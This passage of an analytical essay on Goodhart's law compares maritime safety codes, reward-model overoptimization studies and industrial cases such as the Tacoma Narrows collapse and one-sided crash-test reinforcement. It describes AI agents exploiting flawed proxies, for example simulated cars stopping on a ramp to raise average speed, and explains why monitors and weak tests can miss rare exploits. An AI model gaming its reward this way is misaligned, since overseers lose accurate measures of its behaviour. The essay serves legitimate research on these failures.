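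El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when S and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when G falls to its minimum. For the uniform goal with power-law error, Goodhart's law is strong by the first definition and only weak by the second.

Real damage requires errors that depend on G. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of G, so checking the mean and variance would not reveal a problem. But extreme errors are more common where G is worse, and hard selection favours them. Something similar could happen if badly run ships also kept erratic records. Most of those records would rightly make the ships look bad, but the few with large errors in the ships' favour would top the ranking. Oddly, a thinner tail makes matters worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example.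 Doubling the threshold cuts expected G to an eighth when the error's density falls as x^(−4), and to a thirty-second when it falls as x^(−6).

Critics of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted its independence assumption most. Thomas and Kwa also expect the assumption to fail, because ambitious plans tend to have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors. They also concede that training a network differs from keeping the top scorers. A reader added that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which is extremal Goodhart and doesn't resemble random noise.

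### What errors codified standards have

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a pessimistic conclusion from these theorems. It argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't write down the true goal, so they can't know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. It also argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is a judgment about AI systems rather than a mathematical result, because the theorems establish what follows from each kind of tail but not which kind is common. With a codified standard, the designer has some control over the tail, because it depends partly on how they turn clauses into numbers.

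A ship can get at most one undeserved pass from a pass-or-fail check. A rubric of 50 items worth up to two points each can't overstate a ship's score by more than 100 points, and if the errors on different items are independent and similar in size, their sum will be roughly normal. The errors aren't independent if items share a fault, such as a mis-set clock that makes every turn look early and so affects all the timing items.

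Open-ended counts have no such limit. A standard that awards a point for every hazard a crew reports will give a huge score to a ship whose software files the same report a thousand times. Rates can be worse, because a small denominator magnifies luck. Suppose a ship's score is the number of miles it sails per rule violation. If ten identical ships each sail 2,000 miles with a true rate of one violation per 1,000 miles, each has a 14 per cent chance of recording no violations, which makes its score infinite. There is a 77 per cent chance that this happens to at least one of the ten, and a company that then keeps the ship with the highest score will be choosing on luck alone, since the ships are identical.

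Model-based estimates are harder to judge. If the score is the inverse of a predicted collision risk, a model that wrongly predicts one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand inflates the score a billionfold. Learned reward models don't necessarily have this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. Both are small by current standards. The tests also measured the tail of the reward instead of the tail of its error, and a thin-tailed reward suggests thin-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

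Because nobody knows whether the goal has a heavy tail, Thomas and Kwa recommend building evaluations whose errors have light tails.

### Capping the score

The simplest way to do this is to put a ceiling on S. Take four ships, with values invented for illustration:

| Ship | G | X | S | S capped at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

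Without the cap, the company picks ship C, the worst of the four. With the cap, A, C and D tie, and a random choice among them gives an expected G of 6.7. The cap reduces C's possible gain from error to 5. It also discards the one point that distinguished D from A, so the company can no longer find its best ship.

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on the tail of the error distribution. In the power-law example, capping scores at the level that the top tenth of options reach keeps expected G at 0.90, however hard the company selects. With normal errors of equal variance, the same cap keeps it at 1.24, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 uncapped scores would give 2.29. A pass-or-fail standard has the lowest cap. Under the crossing rule as Müller and colleagues wrote it, a ship that turns 20 degrees in time scores the same as one that turns 40, although the wider turn is easier for the other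 crew to see.

The cap must apply to each behaviour separately. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, limiting a function of the average reward doesn't work, even with a penalty on KL divergence. If a company caps only the average over 100 crossings, at 1 point, a single freak score of 100 brings the average to the cap even if the other 99 crossings score zero.

A cap on S also limits undeserved credit without limiting harm. If S can't exceed k, the error S − G can't exceed k − G, but that is still large when G is very low. For example, if a crossing passes every check and scores 1 point but sinks a ferry, putting G at −1,000, the error is 1,001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest more generally, in a point they call speculative, that when the measure has no long tail, the tail of the error may come from very low values of the goal.

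Choosing at random among the passing options limits this risk, because if a share p of baseline behaviour passes, no manoeuvre becomes more than 1/p times as common. But training seldom breaks ties at random. When all the remaining options get the full score under the standard, other terms in the reward, such as speed or fuel, determine which is chosen, and they may well favour the manoeuvres that pass by the smallest margin.

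### Discounting the score

Another statistical remedy for noisy scores is to shrink them toward the average by multiplying each score's distance from the average by the reliability. Reliability is the share of the variance in S that comes from G, or a/(a + b) in the normal model with independent error. With equal variances it is one half, so the company would forecast a G of 2.29 for a ship that scores 4.58. That forecast is correct on average, and it keeps the company from promising its insurers twice the improvement it can expect.

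But the company still picks the same ship, because multiplying every score by one half leaves their order unchanged. If all options have the same error variance, discounting can't lead to a better choice. Halving the scores only halves the optimization pressure at a given λ.

Discounting changes the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that G has variance 1 and that the error in a single encounter has variance 4. A ship scored on one encounter has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging over 16 independent encounters reduces the error variance to 0.25 and raises the reliability to 0.8. If the ship with one encounter scores 4 and a ship with 16 averages 2, multiplying each score by its reliability gives forecasts of 0.8 and 1.6, so the second ship ranks higher. This correction would be useful for agents like the one Müller and colleagues trained on random traffic,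 which rarely entered an encounter that tested the rule.

However, the designer has to know which scores are noisy. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post describes a case in which the noise depends on G. G is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 if G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, and the expected G of options scoring above a threshold approaches 1 as the threshold rises. If the error were independent of G with the same variance of 4, expected G would grow without limit. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but noisy options with G near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, so they make up a growing share of those that pass as it rises.) The designer can't discount the noisy options separately, because identifying them would require knowing G.

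A constant discount is the wrong correction for heavy-tailed errors, because the best forecast of G first rises with S and then falls. In the power-law example, a score of 1.1 implies an expected G of 0.94, a score of 2 implies 0.69, and a score of 5 implies 0.56. A company that ranked its options by this forecast would prefer the ship that scored 1.1 to the one that scored 5, and searching more widely would never lower the expected G of its choice. To calculate the forecast, the company would need to know the shape of the tail, but only about one option in 700 in baseline practice scores above 2, so it could expect to find only one or two among a thousand recorded crossings.

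## Extremal Goodhart and the limits of the incident record

Averaging over more crossings reduces noise, but it provides no data on manoeuvres that crews never make. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to such behaviour and S and G no longer relate as they did in baseline practice. Manheim and Garrabrant liken one form of it to out-of-sample prediction in statistics. The company makes an error of extrapolation by extending a trend to behaviour it has no data on, whereas regressional Goodhart resembles an error of interpolation, in which the company reads a noisy trend within the range of its data and expects too much from the top scorers.

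### Trends that bend and trends that break

Suppose that ships in a strait pass one another at distances of up to one mile, and that a passing distance of x miles is worth exactly

G = x − 0.1x².

Extra room prevents collisions, but a wide detour eventually takes the ship into other traffic. A standard that awards one point per mile, S = x, stays within 0.1 of the true value, G, over the recorded range of up to one mile. If all distances in that range are equally common, S and G have a correlation above 0.999, with no noise. But an autopilot trained on S will keep widening the distance. G peaks at five miles and is back to zero at ten, where S is 10.

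Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The drafters chose a simple rule, either because they had too few observations to find the true relationship or because they preferred simplicity, and the terms they left out matter only at the extremes. A few trials at five miles would immediately reveal the bend, which thousands more crossings within the first mile would reveal slowly, and only if somebody looked for it.

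Their other form of extremal Goodhart is a change in regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. In their example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, so a given reading above that limit goes with more damage than past records suggest. Observations from below the boundary don't show the change, however precise they are.

The discount that corrects for noise does not help in either case. A company could shrink every score by the factor that is right for ordinary crossings and still send its ships ten miles out of their way.

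### How much silence in the record is worth

A code's clauses come mostly from past accidents, so no clause covers behaviour that nobody has tried, whether or not it is safe. The absence of a clause is therefore stronger evidence that a behaviour is safe when crews have done it often.

Suppose a code is based on a million recorded crossings, and an engineer wonders whether a manoeuvre the code does not mention is safe. The manoeuvre is either harmless or causes an accident one time in ten, and she initially considers the two equally likely. She then learns that no recorded accident involved the manoeuvre.

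| How often crews make the manoeuvre | Expected uses in the record | Expected accidents if dangerous | Chance of a clean record if dangerous | Probability of danger after seeing the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crossing in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% | Just under 50% |

For a common manoeuvre, the clean record is close to proof of safety. For the rarest, it leaves the engineer where she started.

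The code's omission of the manoeuvre does no harm while the manoeuvre stays rare, but training can make it common. If a trained ship uses the one-in-ten-million manoeuvre on every tenth crossing, the next million crossings will include 100,000 uses and, if the manoeuvre is dangerous, about 10,000 accidents. Bridge designers have met the same limit when extending a proven design to longer spans.

The crossing rule as Müller and colleagues formalised it is a plausible example. It gives a ship until 135 seconds into an encounter to turn. Human crews can't time a turn to the second, so those who comply mostly turn well before the deadline. If turning early uses more fuel, a trained ship with exact timing could hold its course until the last moment the rule allows, every time. The master of the other ship, seeing no action for over two minutes, might begin a manoeuvre of his own just as the trained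 ship turns. No inquiry has examined that pattern, because no crew has had the means or a reason to produce it.

Drafters sometimes act before an accident, as they did with the Dover Strait's traffic lanes, so a code can address accidents that haven't happened yet. But those drafters anticipated what human crews were likely to do, which helps little with a ship that times its turns to the second.

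A manoeuvre's absence from the incident record isn't evidence of danger either, since most of what a better radar makes possible is also missing from it. An engineer could make her best guess about how safe untried manoeuvres are. But a hard search for high scores would then favour manoeuvres whose safety she had overestimated, so her guesses would be least reliable for the manoeuvres the search selected.

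### A rare exploit under rising pressure

A small example from Gans makes it possible to follow the whole process. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Gans builds the score from 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent of a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to like:

| Answer | Share in baseline practice | True value G | Spurious feature | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
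| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flashy | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

S and G have a correlation of 0.88 in baseline practice, because flashy answers are too rare to spoil it. Gans gives the two ends of the curve. Expected true value is 0.743 without optimization and tends to 0.4 as optimization becomes extreme, since the flashy answer has the highest score. The values in between are arithmetic, using the weights b·exp(λS):

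| λ | D (nats) | Good | Mediocre | Flashy | E[S] | E[G] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The turning point is near λ = 29, and above about λ = 121 the optimized model does worse than the original.

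As λ rises, the optimizer quickly drops the mediocre answer, which scores 0.14 below the good one, and this produces nearly all the early gain. At the same time, it shifts slowly from the good answer to the flashy one, which scores only 0.02 higher. As long as mediocre answers remain, the gain from dropping them hides this shift. By λ = 30 the share of flashy answers has more than tripled, yet true value is still close to its maximum.

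The score gives almost no hint of the collapse. Between λ = 30 and λ = 200, E[S] rises by 0.014 and E[G] falls by 0.307. (A quantilizer, by contrast, limits how common the flashy answer can become, whatever its score.)

### Gradual decline in language models

In 2022, two teams raised optimization strength in steps and measured the true reward at each step. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized language models against the proxies.

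With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted two formulas to the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the initial gain steeper, and a larger β brings on the decline sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points, at d = α/2β for best-of-n sampling and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the highest gold score. It is the distance at which that score occurs, and the score itself is α²/4β.)

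The formulas also imply that the gain falls fairly slowly past the turning point. At twice the turning point's KL divergence, a best-of-n system keeps 83 per cent of its maximum gain and a reinforcement learning system keeps 92 per cent. The whole gain disappears at 4 times the turning point's divergence for best-of-n sampling and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues matched these curves to the four modes of Goodhart's law. They attributed the gold score's slower initial rise, compared with the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart, and expected causal Goodhart to look similar. They attributed the decline, and so β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the model's answers drift away from the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped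 helping. Larger proxies had smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. They left out adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might break down once models became capable of it.

Attributing the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart is reasonable but untested. Gao and colleagues argue that independent noise with a normal or tightly bounded distribution could never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. But independent errors with a power-law tail would also produce a turning point, as the example in the previous section showed.

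If the attribution is right, it suggests a remedy. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, training a new proxy on fresh data before each one, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. This offsets some of the damage from β but doesn't change the effect of α. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for large k. The equivalent for a safety code would be to revise it each time the trained ships had moved some way from previous practice. Revisions would probably have to be much more frequent than they were for the COLREGs between 1960 and 1972, when twelve years passed between editions, because a training run can cover a great distance in a day.

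The smooth curves average over many prompts, and single prompts look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the correct one. This is a small example of a mismatch between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method can't detect.

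### Sudden shifts in simulated control tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found much less gentle behaviour. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and, for each, varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

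| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty on health costs too small | No | No |
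| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk used instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The clearest case concerns cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was based on short commutes, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, slightly slowing the traffic behind them. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for such a switch to a different kind of behaviour, in which proxy reward jumps and true reward drops sharply.

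They checked three other ways of making an agent more capable, each in one setting. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy. The Riverraid proxy again gave too little weight to smooth movement. That flaw had looked harmless when only network size varied, so varying capability in only one way can miss a problem.

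Some of the nine cases depend on a debatable choice of G. In the COVID-19 simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions imposed before an outbreak is visible, but a public health official might call it good policy.

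The insulin case is closer to a codified standard, because its proxy came from a risk index that medical researchers had developed. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the expected savings on emergency visits. This is a failure only if G is the patient's expenses.

Pan and colleagues compared a modest number of network sizes across a wide range, so an apparently abrupt jump may be a steep slope between two tested sizes. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since a developer who moves from one size to the next still sees no intermediate stage.

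Gao and colleagues found smooth curves and Pan and colleagues found sudden drops, probably in part because Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts. If each prompt has its own point at which the model switches to a worse answer, the average declines gradually even though each individual change is abrupt. A simulated highway is closer to a single prompt. For most of their curves, Gao and colleagues also held the model fixed and optimized it harder, while Pan and colleagues mainly changed the agent itself, and with it the policies that training could find.

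### What later work has confirmed and changed

Besides Khalaf and colleagues' theorem on the shape of the curve, the main addition since 2022 concerns the data used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

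Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model treats the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, then the expected gain is at most

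σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term in K limits what any policy can gain by moving that far. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so on average an answer outside the data is worth no more than one chosen at random. The policy's expected gain can't exceed that of the best relevant answer in the data, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2·log N). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM).

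They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and also held for noisy preferences and both optimization methods.

If p is 1 per cent, an incident record of 1,000 comparisons supports about 3 nats of useful optimization, and one of 10,000 supports about 5.3. Each further tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats. A trade that took fifty years to build its record can't expect another fifty to double the amount of optimization the record supports.

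The analogy is loose, because the theorem assumes that answer quality did not affect which comparisons were chosen, whereas investigators choose cases because they went badly. The theorem also limits the gain but not the harm. It treats an answer outside the data as average in expectation, but a manoeuvre outside an incident record could be far worse than average.

### Why weak tests may give no warning

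A cautious developer might start with gentle optimization, watch for problems, and increase the pressure only if none appear. This works if problems grow steadily, but a rare exploit can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that flashy answers in Gans's example make up one answer in a million instead of one in fifty, and that the rest are split equally between good and mediocre answers.

At λ = 50, about one answer in 184,000 is flashy, and expected G is 0.900. A flawless standard with no flashy answers would give the same figure to five decimal places. The turning point comes at about λ = 91. Expected G is still 0.897 at λ = 400, but it falls to 0.404 at λ = 900. Making the exploit rarer delays the collapse but does not make it less severe. The developer could not determine from any analysis of ordinary test results at λ = 50 which of the two standards she had.

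The correlation between proxy and true reward isn't a dependable warning sign either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs, once for an agent at the start of training and once for the agent with the highest proxy reward. It was usually lower after training but still strongly positive, even in cases where the true reward had fallen. The exception was the merging case with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. A positive correlation is therefore only a weak reason to continue, though a negative one is good reason to stop.

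Developers can also look for strange behaviour without measuring G. Pan and colleagues tested several simple detectors that flag problematic agents by how far their actions differ from those of a trusted agent of moderate ability. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic agent as more anomalous than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic bottleneck but only 45.2 per cent on the COVID-19 task. Another scored 88.1 per cent on the COVID-19 task but 57.1 per cent on one of the merging tasks. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, probably because these detectors measure distance from familiar behaviour, and acceptable behaviour can also be unfamiliar.

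Examining the highest-scoring answers is more informative than examining the average result. In the original example, a developer who draws 100 baseline answers and reads the one with the highest score has an 87 per cent chance of finding a flashy answer, before any training. But if flashy answers are one in a million, she needs almost 700,000 draws for an even chance. A directed search can find them in fewer draws. Müller and colleagues used one to find rule violations, but it looked for low scores. To expose extremal Goodhart, somebody has to look for high scores and then judge, without relying on the standard, whether the behaviour is good.

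### Can a fitted curve predict the turning point?

Gao and colleagues' results seem to count against this pessimism. They chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, and it still held when they tested it up to 10 nats. The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size, so they could predict the peak gold score for different proxies. If such curves are general, a developer could measure the early part, fit α and β, and stop optimizing before the gold score starts to fall.

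Small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted peak when the data come only from the early part of the curve. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25, so that best-of-n sampling peaks at 4 nats. A developer measures the gain at d = 0.25 and d = 0.5, or 0.06 and 0.25 nats, where the true values are 0.234 and 0.438. If the second measurement is too high by 0.01, an error of about 2 per cent, the fitted curve peaks at 8.3 nats, about twice the true value. If it is too low by the same amount, the fitted curve peaks at 2.4 nats, which is far too cautious. Measurements closer to the peak reduce this problem, but taking them requires the developer to optimize closer to the point where the gain starts to fall.

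A formula also has to have the right shape. Gao and colleagues found theirs by experiment and needed a different one for each optimization method. They think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though developers can always measure it.

Later papers are careful on this point. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 combinations of model sizes and reasoning modes, and cautions that the close fit "does not establish a universal scaling law". It cites the small number of combinations, the use of the same learned evaluator to select the models, and the lack of repeated runs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) forecasts the best reward in a large sample from a much smaller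 one. The method assumes that the upper tail of the rewards follows a normal curve, and the paper acknowledges that any forecast beyond the observed range needs some such assumption. The method forecasts only the score, and forecasting G would need a further assumption about how the score and G relate in the tail.

Codified standards are probably less predictable than learned reward models. A reward model's errors are likely to be numerous and small, so their effects add up to a smooth curve. A code has only a few dozen clauses, and a gap in one of them can open up a whole class of manoeuvres at once, as the ramp did for the simulated cars. Averaging over thousands of encounters would smooth the company's chart, but a ship in the one kind of encounter where the trained policy had changed its behaviour would still face the full change.

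A shipping company could collect the missing data in a simulator, where collisions do no harm and G is easy to count. But the simulator's designers would have to use baseline practice to decide how other ships react to the trained one. They know how a human master responds to an early or late turn, but they would again have to extrapolate to predict his response to a manoeuvre he has never seen.

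## Industrial standards under pressure from the firms they govern

Companies looked for cheap ways to meet written criteria long before anyone trained a neural network, and accidents and road measurements later revealed the effect on G. Suspension bridges, crash tests and car emissions are three documented cases. Nobody can state their optimization strength in nats, because nobody has described the full range of designs the engineers started from. But investigators and testing bodies recorded when each standard diverged from its goal, by how much, and how long the repair took.

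### Bridges that met the accepted criteria

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. As Brady recounts in *The 30-year failure cycle*, they picked out bridge failures with a similar history: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 and two box-girder bridges around 1970. Engineers had built each type of bridge successfully for years, but as the spans grew, a factor that had hardly mattered in the early examples became dominant. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" rather than a failure to follow the accepted design approach.

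The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, fits this description best. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first proposed a deck with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022). The final design, by the consultant Leon Moisseiff, replaced the trusses with cheaper solid girders. Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which accounts for the stiffness that the cables add to a bridge and so permits a shallower deck. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives the depth of the girders as 8 feet, or 1/350 of the centre span. The deck's width was 1/72 of the span, an unprecedented ratio. The deck also weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge of 1931.

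On 7 November 1940 the wind at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge reached 42 miles per hour. The deck had been rising and falling 38 times a minute, but it then began to twist at 12 cycles a minute, tilting the roadway 45 degrees each way. Most of the main span fell soon after 11 a.m. The federal board of engineers published its report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the following March. According to the conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, the board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers usually considered, including wind, but that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. Ammann was a leading designer of suspension bridges and had worked extensively with Moisseiff, so he had some interest in a finding that spared the profession's usual methods. But WSDOT also describes the design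 as fully meeting the accepted theory of its day. Engineers still disagree about the exact mechanism of the collapse, though they agree that the span's length, shallow depth, narrow width and light weight contributed.

The collapse is a case of extremal Goodhart. Every design that met the static criteria passed, so the choice among them depended on cost and appearance, which both favoured a light, slender deck. The neglected effect of wind grew as decks became lighter, an example of model insufficiency. The switch to twisting was more like a change in regime. The deck had been moving up and down at intervals since its construction with no evidence of structural damage, but months of observing this motion gave the engineers no data on how the deck would behave once it twisted.

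Older incident records did show the danger. Wind had destroyed light suspension bridges from 1818 onwards, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and added stiff trusses and diagonal stays. These worked so well that the next generation of engineers saw no wind failures and dropped the stays as redundant. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the old cases and wrote that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The same thing could happen to a safety code used as a reward. A clause that has prevented accidents for fifty years looks useless in recent data, so a designer who relied on those data to prune the code would remove it.

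Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, but offered this only as a point for discussion. The engineer Henry Petroski expected another failure around 2000 and thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge. None collapsed, and in American Scientist (2004) he proposed two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both swayed so much that the authorities closed them within days of opening. Counting them stretches the meaning of failure, and a list of failures leaves out the bridge types that engineers extended without trouble. The Tay Bridge also fits the pattern poorly, because its individual spans were within the experience of the time and its designer had badly underestimated the wind.

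The mechanism is better supported than the 30-year cycle. Footbridge designers had always ignored the small sideways push of walking, which did no harm in stiffer bridges. The two new bridges had a natural sideways frequency close to the frequency of people walking in step. Once the deck began to sway, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Before the Solferino opened, testers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose such weaknesses, but it still swayed on its first day.

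### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Moisseiff did not try to get a weak bridge past the criteria, but firms sometimes act on the measure itself. The remaining two modes of Goodhart's law describe how they do this.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises S by an intervention that does not act on what made S and G move together. It depends on the difference between selecting and intervening. A shipping company that hires crews with tidy logbooks is selecting, and it may well get careful crews. If it orders its existing crews to tidy their logbooks, it is intervening, and it gets tidy logbooks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions:

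- **Metric manipulation.** Someone sets S directly, as with the logbooks.
- **Intermediary intervention.** G affects S through something in between, and someone changes that. Suppose a ship's score depends on its insurance claims, which normally reflect its collisions. If the company pays for small collisions itself, the claims fall and the score rises, but the collisions continue.
- **Shared cause intervention.** One factor, such as care, improves both S and G, and someone raises it to the maximum everywhere. Both may improve. But the differences in score that remain come from other factors, so further selection on S does little good.

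Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims who deliberately exploits the measure. The agent may already have had those aims and act on its knowledge of how the regulator will select. Or the regulator may create the conflict by rewarding the measure, so that the agent pursues it as well as its original aims. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second kind a cobra effect, after a story, perhaps untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Typically the agent changes something that affects the measure and that nobody had varied before.

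The two modes overlap, because "causal" describes how S rose and "adversarial" describes who raised it and why. When the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals, with an adversarial motive, manipulated the metric by keeping patients queuing outside in ambulances. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that official figures showed 90 per cent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.

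### Cars strengthened on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 almost every car earned a good rating in its older frontal test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier. Drivers were still dying in crashes where only a front corner hit a tree, a pole or another car, because such impacts often miss the main front structure. IIHS therefore added the small overlap test, in which 25 per cent of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. It ran the test on the driver's side only, because many cars on the road have no front passenger.

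The carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 makers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three others would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the door came open.

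Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that two of the seven, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier intruded substantially further on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used thicker or different metal around the driver. So two of the models were certainly strengthened on one side, and probably four were. The share among all 97 redesigned vehicles is unknown.

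IIHS also repeated its older, 40 per cent overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both would have earned good ratings. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, but testers in countries that drive on the left run the 40 per cent test on the other side of the car. Makers sell many of these models worldwide, so they had reason to protect both sides in the 40 per cent test.

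Before the test existed, a car's two sides were usually similar, so a result for one was a fair guide to the other. Reinforcing only one side changed something that had been nearly constant, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant describe a cobra effect. The method makes this a case of causal Goodhart. Whether it was also adversarial is doubtful, because IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A Hyundai spokesman quoted in the Cars.com article *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* also argued that asymmetrical designs can protect driver and passenger equally well. But his company's Tucson, the only one of the seven vehicles to do well enough for a good rating on both sides, looked symmetrical.

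A small model explains why IIHS could reasonably encourage this. Let d be the protection of the driver, p that of the front passenger, and w the share of crashes in which somebody is sitting in the passenger seat. Then roughly

G = d + w·p and S = d.

A maker that strengthens both sides equally gains 1 + w points of G for every point of S, while one that strengthens only the driver's side gains one point of G. The standard stays faithful in both cases, since a higher S still means a higher G. If each side costs the same to strengthen and w is below 1, a maker with a small budget raises G the most by starting with the driver's side. The problem arises when the maker stops there and never strengthens the passenger's side. In 2014 more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States.

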